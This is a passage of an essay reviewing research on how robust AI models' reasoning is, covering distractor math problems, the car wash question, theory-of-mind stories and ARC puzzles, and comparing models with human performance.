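School word problems require some everyday knowledge, which letter-string problems deliberately leave out. Mitchell uses one about kiwis in her 2026 essay in The Yale Review as evidence that AI systems are brittle. In the problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have?

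The size of the kiwis doesn't matter, so the answer is:

44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190

Two of the models that researchers at Apple tested, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B, took away the five small kiwis:

44 + 58 + (2 × 44 − 5) = 185

### How Apple altered the problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 test problems from GSM8K and altered them in stages. GSM8K is a popular benchmark of more than 8,000 grade-school problems that need only the four basic operations.

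1. They turned each problem into a template by marking the names and numbers that could change. They gave each number a range, and added conditions such as that the answer must be a whole number.
2. They filled in each template 50 times. This gave 5,000 new problems that took the same steps to solve as the originals.
3. For a further set, they added a remark to each problem that sounded relevant but had no effect on the answer.

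They tested 25 models, showing each one eight solved problems first and asking it to work step by step. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
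| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |

When only the names changed, the models scored close to their original results. New numbers lowered the scores more.

The irrelevant remark lowered every model's score far more than changing the names and numbers did. Among models that did well on the ordinary problems, the stronger ones lost less. Gemma 2 27B lost about two-thirds of its score, GPT-4o a third and o1-preview a sixth. But even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, made odd mistakes. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at given prices, and the irrelevant remark is that prices were 10% lower last year. The model took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

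Mirzadeh and colleagues showed some models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant remark, which should have made it clear which numbers to use. The stronger models did no better, though some weak ones improved a lot. The researchers concluded that LLMs copy patterns of reasoning from their training data, where problems probably contained only the information needed to solve them.

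### Which of the drops are real

The small drops from new names and numbers may be mostly chance. A model that gets 88% of such problems right in the long run could easily score between 82% and 94% on a set of 100. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov compared each model's scores on the original and new problems in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), and found no statistically significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the new problems and one did significantly better.

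They also noticed that some of the new problems had bigger numbers than the originals. One original problem is about 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with smaller ones. That 4.5-point difference equals most of the model's overall drop, and it has nothing to do with understanding the problem.

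Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models, all small. Eight showed a significant change in score, and the bigger numbers could explain the change in four of those.

Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops aren't significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that anyone who truly understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever the people in it are called, so it's wrong to treat each answer as a weighted coin toss. This reply is reasonable for changed names but weaker for changed numbers, since someone who understands a problem perfectly can still make a mistake when adding.

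None of this shows that the models can handle irrelevant remarks. Ivanova and her coauthors found that such remarks significantly lowered every model's score, and Długosz and colleagues didn't test their effect.

### Taking the remark as a hint

A more serious objection is that the models may have treated the remarks as hints. People usually mention things for a reason, especially in a math problem, so a solver might reasonably assume that the five small kiwis should be subtracted.

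*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this idea on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple never released the problems containing added remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones in the same style. Scores on these fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 problems whose remarks it judged truly irrelevant. On those, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

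Both studies tested GPT-4o, so better models can't be the whole explanation. The choice of remarks evidently matters a great deal, and some of Apple's were ambiguous. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful person might ask what that means. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated food and answered $39.

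But the filter may have removed real failures along with the unfair questions. If LLMs are bad at recognizing what is irrelevant, an LLM is a poor judge of which remarks to throw out. One discarded remark was that an item had been on sale for €12 last month, which most people would probably ignore when working out today's bill. When a second LLM did the filtering, it kept 36% of the remarks, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, but the drop in accuracy still nearly vanished.

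The hint explanation is also weak for the kiwi problem itself. However seriously Oliver takes the remark, he still has the small kiwis.

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they wouldn't expect a grade-school student who understood the math to be so inconsistent, but they didn't test any students, and the rerun had no human group either. We therefore know that the irrelevant remarks mislead models, but not how much more they mislead models than people. The case for brittleness, as defined here, is incomplete without testing people on the same problems.

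### Distraction in newer tests

Researchers have since varied the amount of irrelevant text more systematically. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) reports that models made more errors with each irrelevant statement added to a math problem, and that errors increased faster when the solution needed more steps. The extra statements led models to choose wrong steps and make arithmetic mistakes. Training on problems with difficult distractions made models more robust, even on kinds of problems they hadn't trained on. This fits the explanation that earlier models failed because their training problems rarely contained irrelevant information.

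Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably solve the problem. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tested AI agents that use tools while receiving irrelevant or faulty information. In most settings, models were less robust with reasoning switched on than models without it. The reasoning models often failed to filter out the noise and made up reasons why it mattered, similar to the way o1-preview found a use for last year's prices.

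### Whether to walk or drive to the car wash

In February 2026 another everyday question spread across social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 meters away, should you walk or drive? The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but most chatbots recommended walking.

Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked each model ten times:

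| Times the model said "drive" | Models |
|---|---|
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Grok-4 |
| 7 or 8 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning, GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 |
| 0 | 33 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model |

This test did have a human group of 10,000 people who answered the same question online, and 71.5% of them chose "drive". The rest got it wrong, perhaps because they answered quickly. GPT-5 did about as well as the human group.

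More capable models did not always do better. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small older model, always answered correctly, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times. Some right answers were based on bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar Pro sometimes chose driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food to replace them causes pollution.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore argue that a right answer here is ambiguous. A model might say "drive" because it has taken the car into account or because it tends to recommend driving. To tell these apart, they also ask about a case where the hidden requirement is gone, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices that differ by a small edit, such as replacing a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp. Their measure is:

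selectivity = share of cautious choices when the requirement applies − share when it doesn't

"Cautious" here means the option that satisfies the requirement, such as driving. The score is 0 for a model that always outputs "drive" and 1 for a model that always responds correctly to the edit.

| | Cautious choice when needed | Cautious choice when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
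| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Nine of the ten models tested were less selective than people, though the best were close. The comparison slightly favors people, because the researchers used the same human ratings to choose which questions to keep.

Li and colleagues also added irrelevant clauses, such as one about the couch's light gray cover. These changed the models' choices by less than three percentage points. The clauses contained no number that a model might wrongly use, which may be why they had so much less effect than the remarks in Apple's problems. The human raters saw the clauses too, but the researchers kept only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agreed, so the ratings don't measure how often such clauses mislead people.

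Numbers seem to be especially distracting. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that involve something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded them with figures that suggest a calculation. The more figures a request contained, the less often the 12 models pointed out the problem and refused. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 54.8% of the time, GPT-5.5 45.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 14.4%.

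These low scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers selected requests that a strong model had got wrong. The scores also depend on the form of the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most selective model when Li and colleagues gave it two options, but it did very badly when it had to object to the request itself.

All these models are older than the best ones of December 2026. A newer model that says "drive" may have learned the answer from the many online discussions of the question, so the original wording is no longer much of a test.

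### Small kiwis and parked cars

The kiwi error seems to have little to do with core knowledge. Knowing that a small kiwi is still a kiwi is common sense, but a model could know this and still subtract five if it has learned that school problems normally require using every number. That shortcut would also explain why o1-preview applied last year's discount. An infant's grasp of objects and quantities would not prevent that mistake.

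Paired problems could separate the two explanations. In one version, five of Oliver's kiwis are small, and in the other he drops five in a river. A model that subtracts out of habit should subtract five both times, while a model that understands the story should subtract only the lost kiwis. If a model still subtracted the small kiwis when their number appeared in a footnote about something else, habit would be an even more likely cause.

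The car wash question is closer to core knowledge because it depends on where an object is. A parked car stays put unless something moves it, which resembles what infants expect of objects. Li and colleagues found that models did worst when an object had to be at the destination, making the cautious choice 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the average model chose driving only 46% of the time. If models fail because they lack core knowledge, their failures should cluster in this way.

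However, another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the models had some of the relevant knowledge but gave it too little weight. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and measured how strongly each of seven open models preferred walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. The preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both trips, but the need to wash the car shifted the answer toward driving by a roughly constant amount. If a model had fully applied the requirement to bring the car, distance would not have affected its answer about the car wash.

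Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never chose driving when given only the question, but did so 85% of the time when the instructions made it describe the situation and the task before answering. Telling it about the car, including where it was parked, raised the rate to only 30%. So the model benefited more from stating its goal than from receiving facts about the car.

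However, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right every time with those instructions alone, but at most 30% of the time when they were part of a long prompt like those companies use in their products. Some of the improvement may also come from making the model more likely to recommend driving in general. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for reaching its goal, it made cautious choices more often when they weren't needed and became slightly less selective.

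Wu and colleagues make the strongest claim that the knowledge is present but suppressed. They took cases in which four models had noticed that a request was impossible but had gone along with it anyway. When asked about the impossibility directly, without the surrounding task, the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. But the models had already noticed the problem in these cases. The researchers didn't repeat the test on cases where a model had noticed nothing, which are the ones where the knowledge might have been missing.

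## Stories about false beliefs with one detail changed

Psychologists have long tested children with stories that depend on where somebody *thinks* an object is, rather than on its actual location, as in the car wash question. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and then Anne moves the marble to a box. The children are asked where Sally will look when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move the marble.

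To answer correctly, a child has to set aside what they know about the marble and work from what Sally knows. Children find this difficult at three and begin to manage it at about four. In another version, the child learns that a box labeled as crayons holds candy, then has to predict what someone who hasn't looked inside will expect to find. Psychologists use these false-belief tasks to test theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, want and know.

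### Kosinski's scores

In early 2023, Kosinski reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that LLMs had learned to solve false-belief tasks. Models from before 2020 could solve hardly any of his 40 tasks. The first GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40%, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds. GPT-3.5, from November 2022, solved 90%.

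A model could do well on these tasks by always assuming that the character is wrong. In a revised version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), Kosinski therefore added stories in which the character knows the truth. In one, she opens the container and looks inside, and in another, a relative tells her what it contains. He also swapped the objects in every story, and asked about the facts as well as the character's belief. A model had to get 16 answers right to solve one task. If it guessed between two words each time, it would succeed about once in 65,000 attempts.

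Under these rules, and with some corrections to the stories, GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 20%, and the version from January 2022 solved only 5% of the tasks. GPT-4's score fell much less, from 95% to 75%. It solved 90% of the container tasks and 60% of the tasks with a moved object. Kosinski compared its total score with that of six-year-olds, although scoring in studies of children is usually more lenient.

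### Popcorn in a transparent bag

The psychologist Tomer Ullman had responded to the first version almost at once. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he changed small details in two of the stories that GPT-3.5 had solved.

One of the original stories is about a bag full of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before. She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 then had to complete sentences about Sam. It correctly gave "popcorn" a probability of 100% when she had opened the bag and looked inside, and "chocolate" 99% when the sentence was about what she believed before opening it.

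Ullman then changed the story so that the bag was made of transparent plastic. Sam can now see the popcorn, so she shouldn't believe the label. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%.

In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves it to a box. Ullman made four changes to each story:

| Story | What changed | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
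| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Popcorn | Sam can't read | 98% |
| Popcorn | A friend she believes has told her what is inside | 97% |
| Popcorn | Sam filled and labeled the bag herself | 87% |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | 94% |
| Cat | The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

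The model's answers also depended on how the prompt was written. When asked to complete the sentence "She loves eating" in the story about the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 preferred "popcorn" to "chocolate" by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported the opposite because his prompt contained an extra space, which tipped the answer to "chocolate". An extra space probably wouldn't change a person's answer, so this is a clear case of brittleness.

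Ullman argued that a few failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized answers, and a score of 99% would not show that.

Kosinski replied that eight examples built from two tasks don't show how often a model fails. He also suggested that GPT-3.5 might simply not understand transparency. He compared the model to poor children who failed an item on an intelligence test because they had never heard of a regatta.

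### From seeing to knowing

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tested that suggestion and several others. They took 14 stories about transparent containers and spelled out one step of the reasoning at a time. Each model answered each version of a story 20 times, choosing between two options, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
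|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is see-through | 19% | 20% |
| The container is transparent and anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She reads the label, looks at the container and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| The same, but she recognizes what the label says | not tested | 27% |
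| The same, but she visualizes what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Explaining transparency made no difference, so a gap in vocabulary probably wasn't the problem. Mentioning that the character looked at the container helped somewhat, and saying that she recognized the contents helped much more. The controls in the last two rows show that neither a longer story nor a mention of her mental state accounts for most of the larger improvement.

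Pi and colleagues conclude that the models failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container knows what it holds. This looks more like a gap in everyday knowledge than an inability to reason about minds, since GPT-4 could usually predict what the character would think once it had that fact. But the distinction isn't clean, because the missing inference is from what a person sees to what she knows, and Pi and colleagues say that such inferences are arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. The wording that helped GPT-4 succeed also comes close to giving away the answer.

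Kosinski tested the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 as Pi's group. It solved 90% of his container tasks, each of which included a control where the character opens the container and looks inside. So GPT-4 usually connected seeing with knowing when somebody opened a bag, but not when somebody looked at a transparent one. Skewed training data could explain the difference, since stories about opening things are presumably far more common than stories about transparent containers with false labels.

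### People get some of them wrong too

Ullman assumed that these changes were trivial for people. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. On ordinary false-belief stories, people, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 all made almost no mistakes. The researchers then gave Ullman-style alterations to the models and to 757 people. The GPT models did badly, as before, but people also failed on half of the alterations.

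This weakens the case for brittleness but doesn't remove it. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) points out that the models still did significantly worse than the human participants.

They also suggest why such stories might mislead anyone. Readers expect each detail in a written story to matter, so a sentence about the label hints that Sam will rely on it, whereas a label in a puppet show is one of many things to look at. One published test item even describes a label as "confusingly" wrong, which prepares the reader for a confused character. The small kiwis may have misled models in a similar way.

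Besides reasoning about minds, altered stories may also require thinking about materials or keeping track of a longer plot. Hu and colleagues therefore warn that a wrong answer might come from one of these extra demands. They recommend testing each demand separately and measuring how well people do instead of assuming that people answer everything correctly.

### Models of 2025

Newer models have largely mastered the standard task. In one experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100% to the container where the character would look, at every level of reasoning effort tested. GPT-4o assigned it 43% in one condition and about 77% in others.

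Models still have trouble with altered stories. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new stories based on seven of Ullman's eight changes, because newer models might have trained on the originals. They tested the reasoning models GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini on two items for each change.

On stories about a misleading label, the models usually got full marks. Claude got full marks on all eight, but on only three when the researchers switched its reasoning off. In one story, Jake fills a shoe box with toys and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label. When the researchers asked why, it reversed its answer. De Haan and colleagues take such cases as evidence that reasoning helps models find the right answer more reliably, without giving them a new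 ability.

The results were very different for the stories about moved objects. All four models scored perfectly when another character had told the owner about the move. When the containers were transparent, only GPT-5 scored above zero, and it got half marks. When the object sat on top of the containers, every model scored zero. In one such story, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest.

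De Haan and colleagues think the difference is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. Alternatively, Claude may have matched the story to a familiar plot and given the usual ending. The question may also have been unclear, since Adu might head for the chest before noticing the flower. The researchers didn't test any people on these stories, so the zeros are weaker evidence than they look.

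Reasoning doesn't help on every test of this kind. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models generally did no better than similar models that answer directly. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did worse with more reasoning effort. But DeepSeek-R1 did much better on one benchmark when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, so some of its errors came from the format.

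Models can score much lower when a program searches for difficult stories to test them on. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that Sclar and colleagues generated stories in which characters come and go, talk and move things. On the stories their program picked as hard, GPT-4o got 9% right and Llama 3.1 70B got none. These scores show that failures are easy to find, but they don't measure how common failures are.

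A different kind of test requires models to use beliefs to plan. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models may predict someone's belief in words and then fail to act on the prediction. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan actions that would give other characters certain beliefs, without persuading them through conversation. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks, more than the human participants, though changes in context affected it more than them. Its success is hard to explain as recall of the Sally story. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the best models of December 2026 probably do better.

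### How close the stories come to core knowledge

This test comes closest to the core knowledge of agents among the altered-task tests in text. The original task is too hard for infants, but several of Ullman's changes make it easier by removing the false belief. When the bag is transparent, the solver only has to connect what Sam sees with what she knows, and even newborns are sensitive to where a face is looking. GPT-3.5 passed the original task but failed this easier version. Mitchell's explanation predicts this pattern for a system that has learned how such stories go but lacks a basic grasp of other minds. Her explanation applies less to the changes that involve reading or phone calls, which infants know nothing about.

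The later results fit Mitchell's argument less well. The reasoning models usually handled transparent containers in the stories about labels but not in those about moved objects, although both depend on understanding that people know what they can see. A model that lacked this understanding should fail both. Perhaps the models have it but apply it unevenly, or have learned the answers to Ullman's widely known popcorn story.

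Sahin and colleagues investigated how two open models solve the standard task. They studied the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another.

1. They gave the model two stories that differed in one respect, such as whether Alice saw a food truck move.
2. They recorded what a head produced for the first story and inserted it while the model processed the second.
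3. If the answer shifted in the expected direction, that head carried relevant information.

The researchers found one group of heads that signaled whether Alice's belief was out of date, and a later group that retrieved the matching location. The first group also signaled whether a photograph was out of date, as when someone photographs the truck and it then drives away. It did the same for computer code in which a copied list keeps its old values after the original changes. When the researchers added the signal from photographs to stories about beliefs, it shifted the answers slightly more than the signal from belief stories did. The signal from code had about three-quarters of that effect.

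This is good evidence against the models having merely memorized stories about Sally. However, their method differs from the separate system for agents that Spelke's theory describes in people. The models seem to treat a belief as one more kind of outdated copy. That is enough when the story makes clear whether the copy is out of date, but a belief, unlike a photograph, can change when someone walks into the room. A model also needs to know what makes a belief change, and the failures with transparent containers suggest that this is the weak point. Sahin and colleagues used simple stories built on three templates, so they don't know whether the models use the same heads for harder ones.

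### Telling the concept from the published examples

Ullman expected later models to pass his altered tests, and apologized in a footnote for giving them the examples to train on. He argued that even if they passed, people could doubt that the models had a theory of mind and still trust the test for children, who learn from far less text. Hu and colleagues call the problem "training away". A company can correct a model on each published failure without teaching it to reason about beliefs in general, much as someone can add lines to a multiplication table without teaching a model to multiply.

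A convincing test would start with an open model that nobody updates and whose training text researchers can search. The stories would let characters learn the truth in ways that the published tests don't use. Sam might see the popcorn in a mirror, or feel that the bag is too light for chocolate. Each story would need a second version in which the clue fails, for example because the mirror faces the wall, and the model would get credit only for answering both correctly. People would have to take the same test.

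As with the car wash questions, the partner stories would expose a bias that looks like understanding. Strachan and colleagues used a story in which Lisa calls Jill's curtains horrible, not knowing Jill has just bought them. Llama 2 beat people at recognizing that speakers like Lisa didn't know. But in further stories, it was not significantly more likely to answer that the speaker knew when the story implied this than when the story gave no clue. GPT-4 had the opposite problem. It often answered that there wasn't enough information, but it was always right when asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know.

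In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend borrowing from research on animals and children, where scientists rule out simpler explanations and combine several kinds of evidence. Researchers can also control what an LLM learns, so they could train one on text without false-belief tests or discussions of them and see whether it still solves the new stories. They could then repeat Sahin and colleagues' experiment on those stories. If the heads that signal Sally's outdated belief stop doing so when she sees the marble in a mirror, the model is probably applying a general rule about what people know.

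## ARC puzzles and the rules models give for their answers

Stories about Sally or Sam test what a model knows about other minds, but a model can also fail them by misreading a sentence. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) avoids this problem because its puzzles consist of colored grids. The AI researcher François Chollet designed them to require little beyond a basic grasp of objects, number and space, so they are an obvious test of the knowledge that Mitchell says machines lack. Her research group has used puzzles of this kind to study both the answers that models give and the rules they offer to explain them.

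### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his measure averages this ratio over many tasks:

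difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalizing is harder when the test differs more from the practice. If two systems reach the same skill after the same experience, the one that started with less knowledge is more intelligent.

A fair comparison between people and machines therefore needs a test that relies only on knowledge both can have. Chollet listed the knowledge that ARC assumes, which he called its priors:

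- **Objects.** Cells that touch or share a color form an object. Objects persist when something covers part of them, and they affect one another by contact.
- **Goals.** Some pairs of grids look like the start and end of a purposeful action, such as finding an efficient path to a target.
- **Number.** Solvers may have to count, sort, compare, add or subtract quantities up to about ten.
- **Geometry.** Puzzles involve lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, and being inside or outside something.

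Chollet based his list of priors on Spelke's core systems, but it doesn't match them closely. ARC puzzles can require an exact count, not just an approximate one. Spelke's principles describe how objects move, and nothing moves in an ARC grid. Chollet also thought solvers might not strictly need the prior about goals. A machine could therefore do well on ARC without knowing much of what infants know about solid objects and people.

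### How a puzzle works

Each puzzle gives a few examples of an input grid and the matching output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the output grid for a new input, including choosing the output's height and width. Grids have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colors, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing the published puzzles should not be enough to solve the hidden ones.

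In one of Chollet's examples, a red shape moves toward a blue one until they touch. A smaller puzzle of the same kind might look like this in the digits that LLMs usually receive, where 0 is black, 1 is blue and 2 is red:

```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
0200     0000      0000     0000      0100
0000  →  0000      0201  →  0021      0000  →  ?
0000     0200      0000     0000      0000
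0100     0100      0000     0000      0200
```

1. In the first example, the blue square stays where it is and the red one moves down two rows.
2. "Move red down two rows" fails on the second example, where red moves one column to the right.
3. In both examples red ends up next to blue, so the rule is probably that red moves toward blue until they touch.
4. In the test grid, red therefore moves up to the second row.

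Another rule also fits: the larger number moves toward the smaller one. It gives the same answer, so a right answer doesn't reveal which rule the solver used. A person looking at colored squares wouldn't think of the second rule.

### Scores from 2019 to 2026

In 2019 Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to tackle ARC. A 2024 contest offered $600,000 for a program that got more than 85% of a hidden set right, and the best entry got about 54%. Its developers had trained an LLM further on such puzzles and let it keep training during the test. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 then scored 76% at low effort and nearly 88% at high effort on another unpublished set, according to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set.

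Chollet and his colleagues renamed the original test ARC-AGI-1 and made harder ones. For ARC-AGI-2, they removed puzzles that a program could solve by brute-force search, and most of the new puzzles combine several rules. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

| Test | High score | People |
|---|---|---|
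| ARC-AGI-1 | nearly 88%, o3 preview, 2024 | 64% on average, on an easier set |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25%, Yi-Chia Chen's contest entry, 2026 | most people can solve most puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-3, model keeps only its notes | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | people can solve every game |
| ARC-AGI-3, model keeps its reasoning | 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | people can solve every game |

Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 had been only 24.03% a year earlier. The contest is also cheap to enter by the standards of AI research. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives a computing limit of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

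The two results on ARC-AGI-3 come from the same model. In the first setup, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the second, the software also preserved the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. The second setup cost about $19,000 and the first about $26,000, according to ARC Prize (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI had reported a similar effect with an earlier model in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when the setup preserved its reasoning. The official scores were a poor measure of what these models understood about the games.

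ARC-AGI-3 also challenges Mitchell's argument. Its designers say that the games contain only core-knowledge concepts, and the rules are new to the player. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote down the rules in its own shorthand, as a compact model of how each game worked, and used this to plan. In March 2026, Mitchell said that LLMs lacked the capacity to deal with novelty through world models and analogy. Six months later, Astra was doing much of this, at least in small grid games.

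### What a high score shows

To solve these puzzles, a system needs something that functions as an object concept on a grid, but solving them doesn't show that it has an infant's knowledge of objects. The small network described in Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles and 7% of ARC-AGI-2 after training from scratch for an hour and a half on ARC puzzles alone. Vakde points out that every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. The network may have learned something like cohesion from colored squares, but it can't have learned that a toy hidden under a cloth still exists.

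The strongest systems combine many components. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one built on an open LLM. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents separately write programs that transform the grids and test these programs on the examples. Another agent then inspects the results and revises the answers. For ARC-AGI-3, each agent tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules. The system scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the public leaderboards, and Frieder concludes that no single component accounts for these scores. Testing programs on the examples probably catches many mistakes that a model would make if it answered directly.

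### AlexNot and built-in knowledge

Chollet expected progress to come from a different kind of system. He proposed writing core knowledge into a small programming language, then searching for programs in that language that turn each input into its output. A 2026 program called AlexNot is close to this idea. It has no neural network, and its designers supplied its knowledge by hand, as Copycat's designers did with the alphabet.

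*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes three parts of AlexNot. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on core knowledge suggest promising steps. An evolutionary search then tests and improves many candidate programs. The third part favors programs that best compress the examples, which are short programs that reproduce the grids with few errors. The schema network that played Breakout used a similar penalty for complicated rules.

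AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. The top three contest entries of 2025 did about as well on the hidden puzzles but cost more than 5,000 times as much. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the best purely neural entry of 2025, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The winning score in 2025 was 24.03%, so AlexNot seems to have added several points, although the two scores may come from different sets of puzzles.

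These results show that a little built-in knowledge can replace a lot of training. By Chollet's definition this is impressive, since AlexNot learns each rule from a handful of examples. But the scores don't separate the value of its core knowledge from that of its search, and its designers could look at the public puzzles while they built it. The systems that passed 85% a few months later did far better than AlexNot. The comparison supports Sutton's bitter lesson more than the view that designers have to build in core knowledge.

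### Puzzles grouped by concept

An average score over unrelated puzzles doesn't show which concepts a solver has. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) therefore introduced a simpler set of puzzles based on 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "above and below" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, making 480 test grids in total. A solver that has a concept should be able to handle all its variations.

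*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) reports that people got 91% of these puzzles right, compared with 52% for the program that had won an earlier ARC contest and 25% for GPT-4. When only first attempts count, the human score is 73%.

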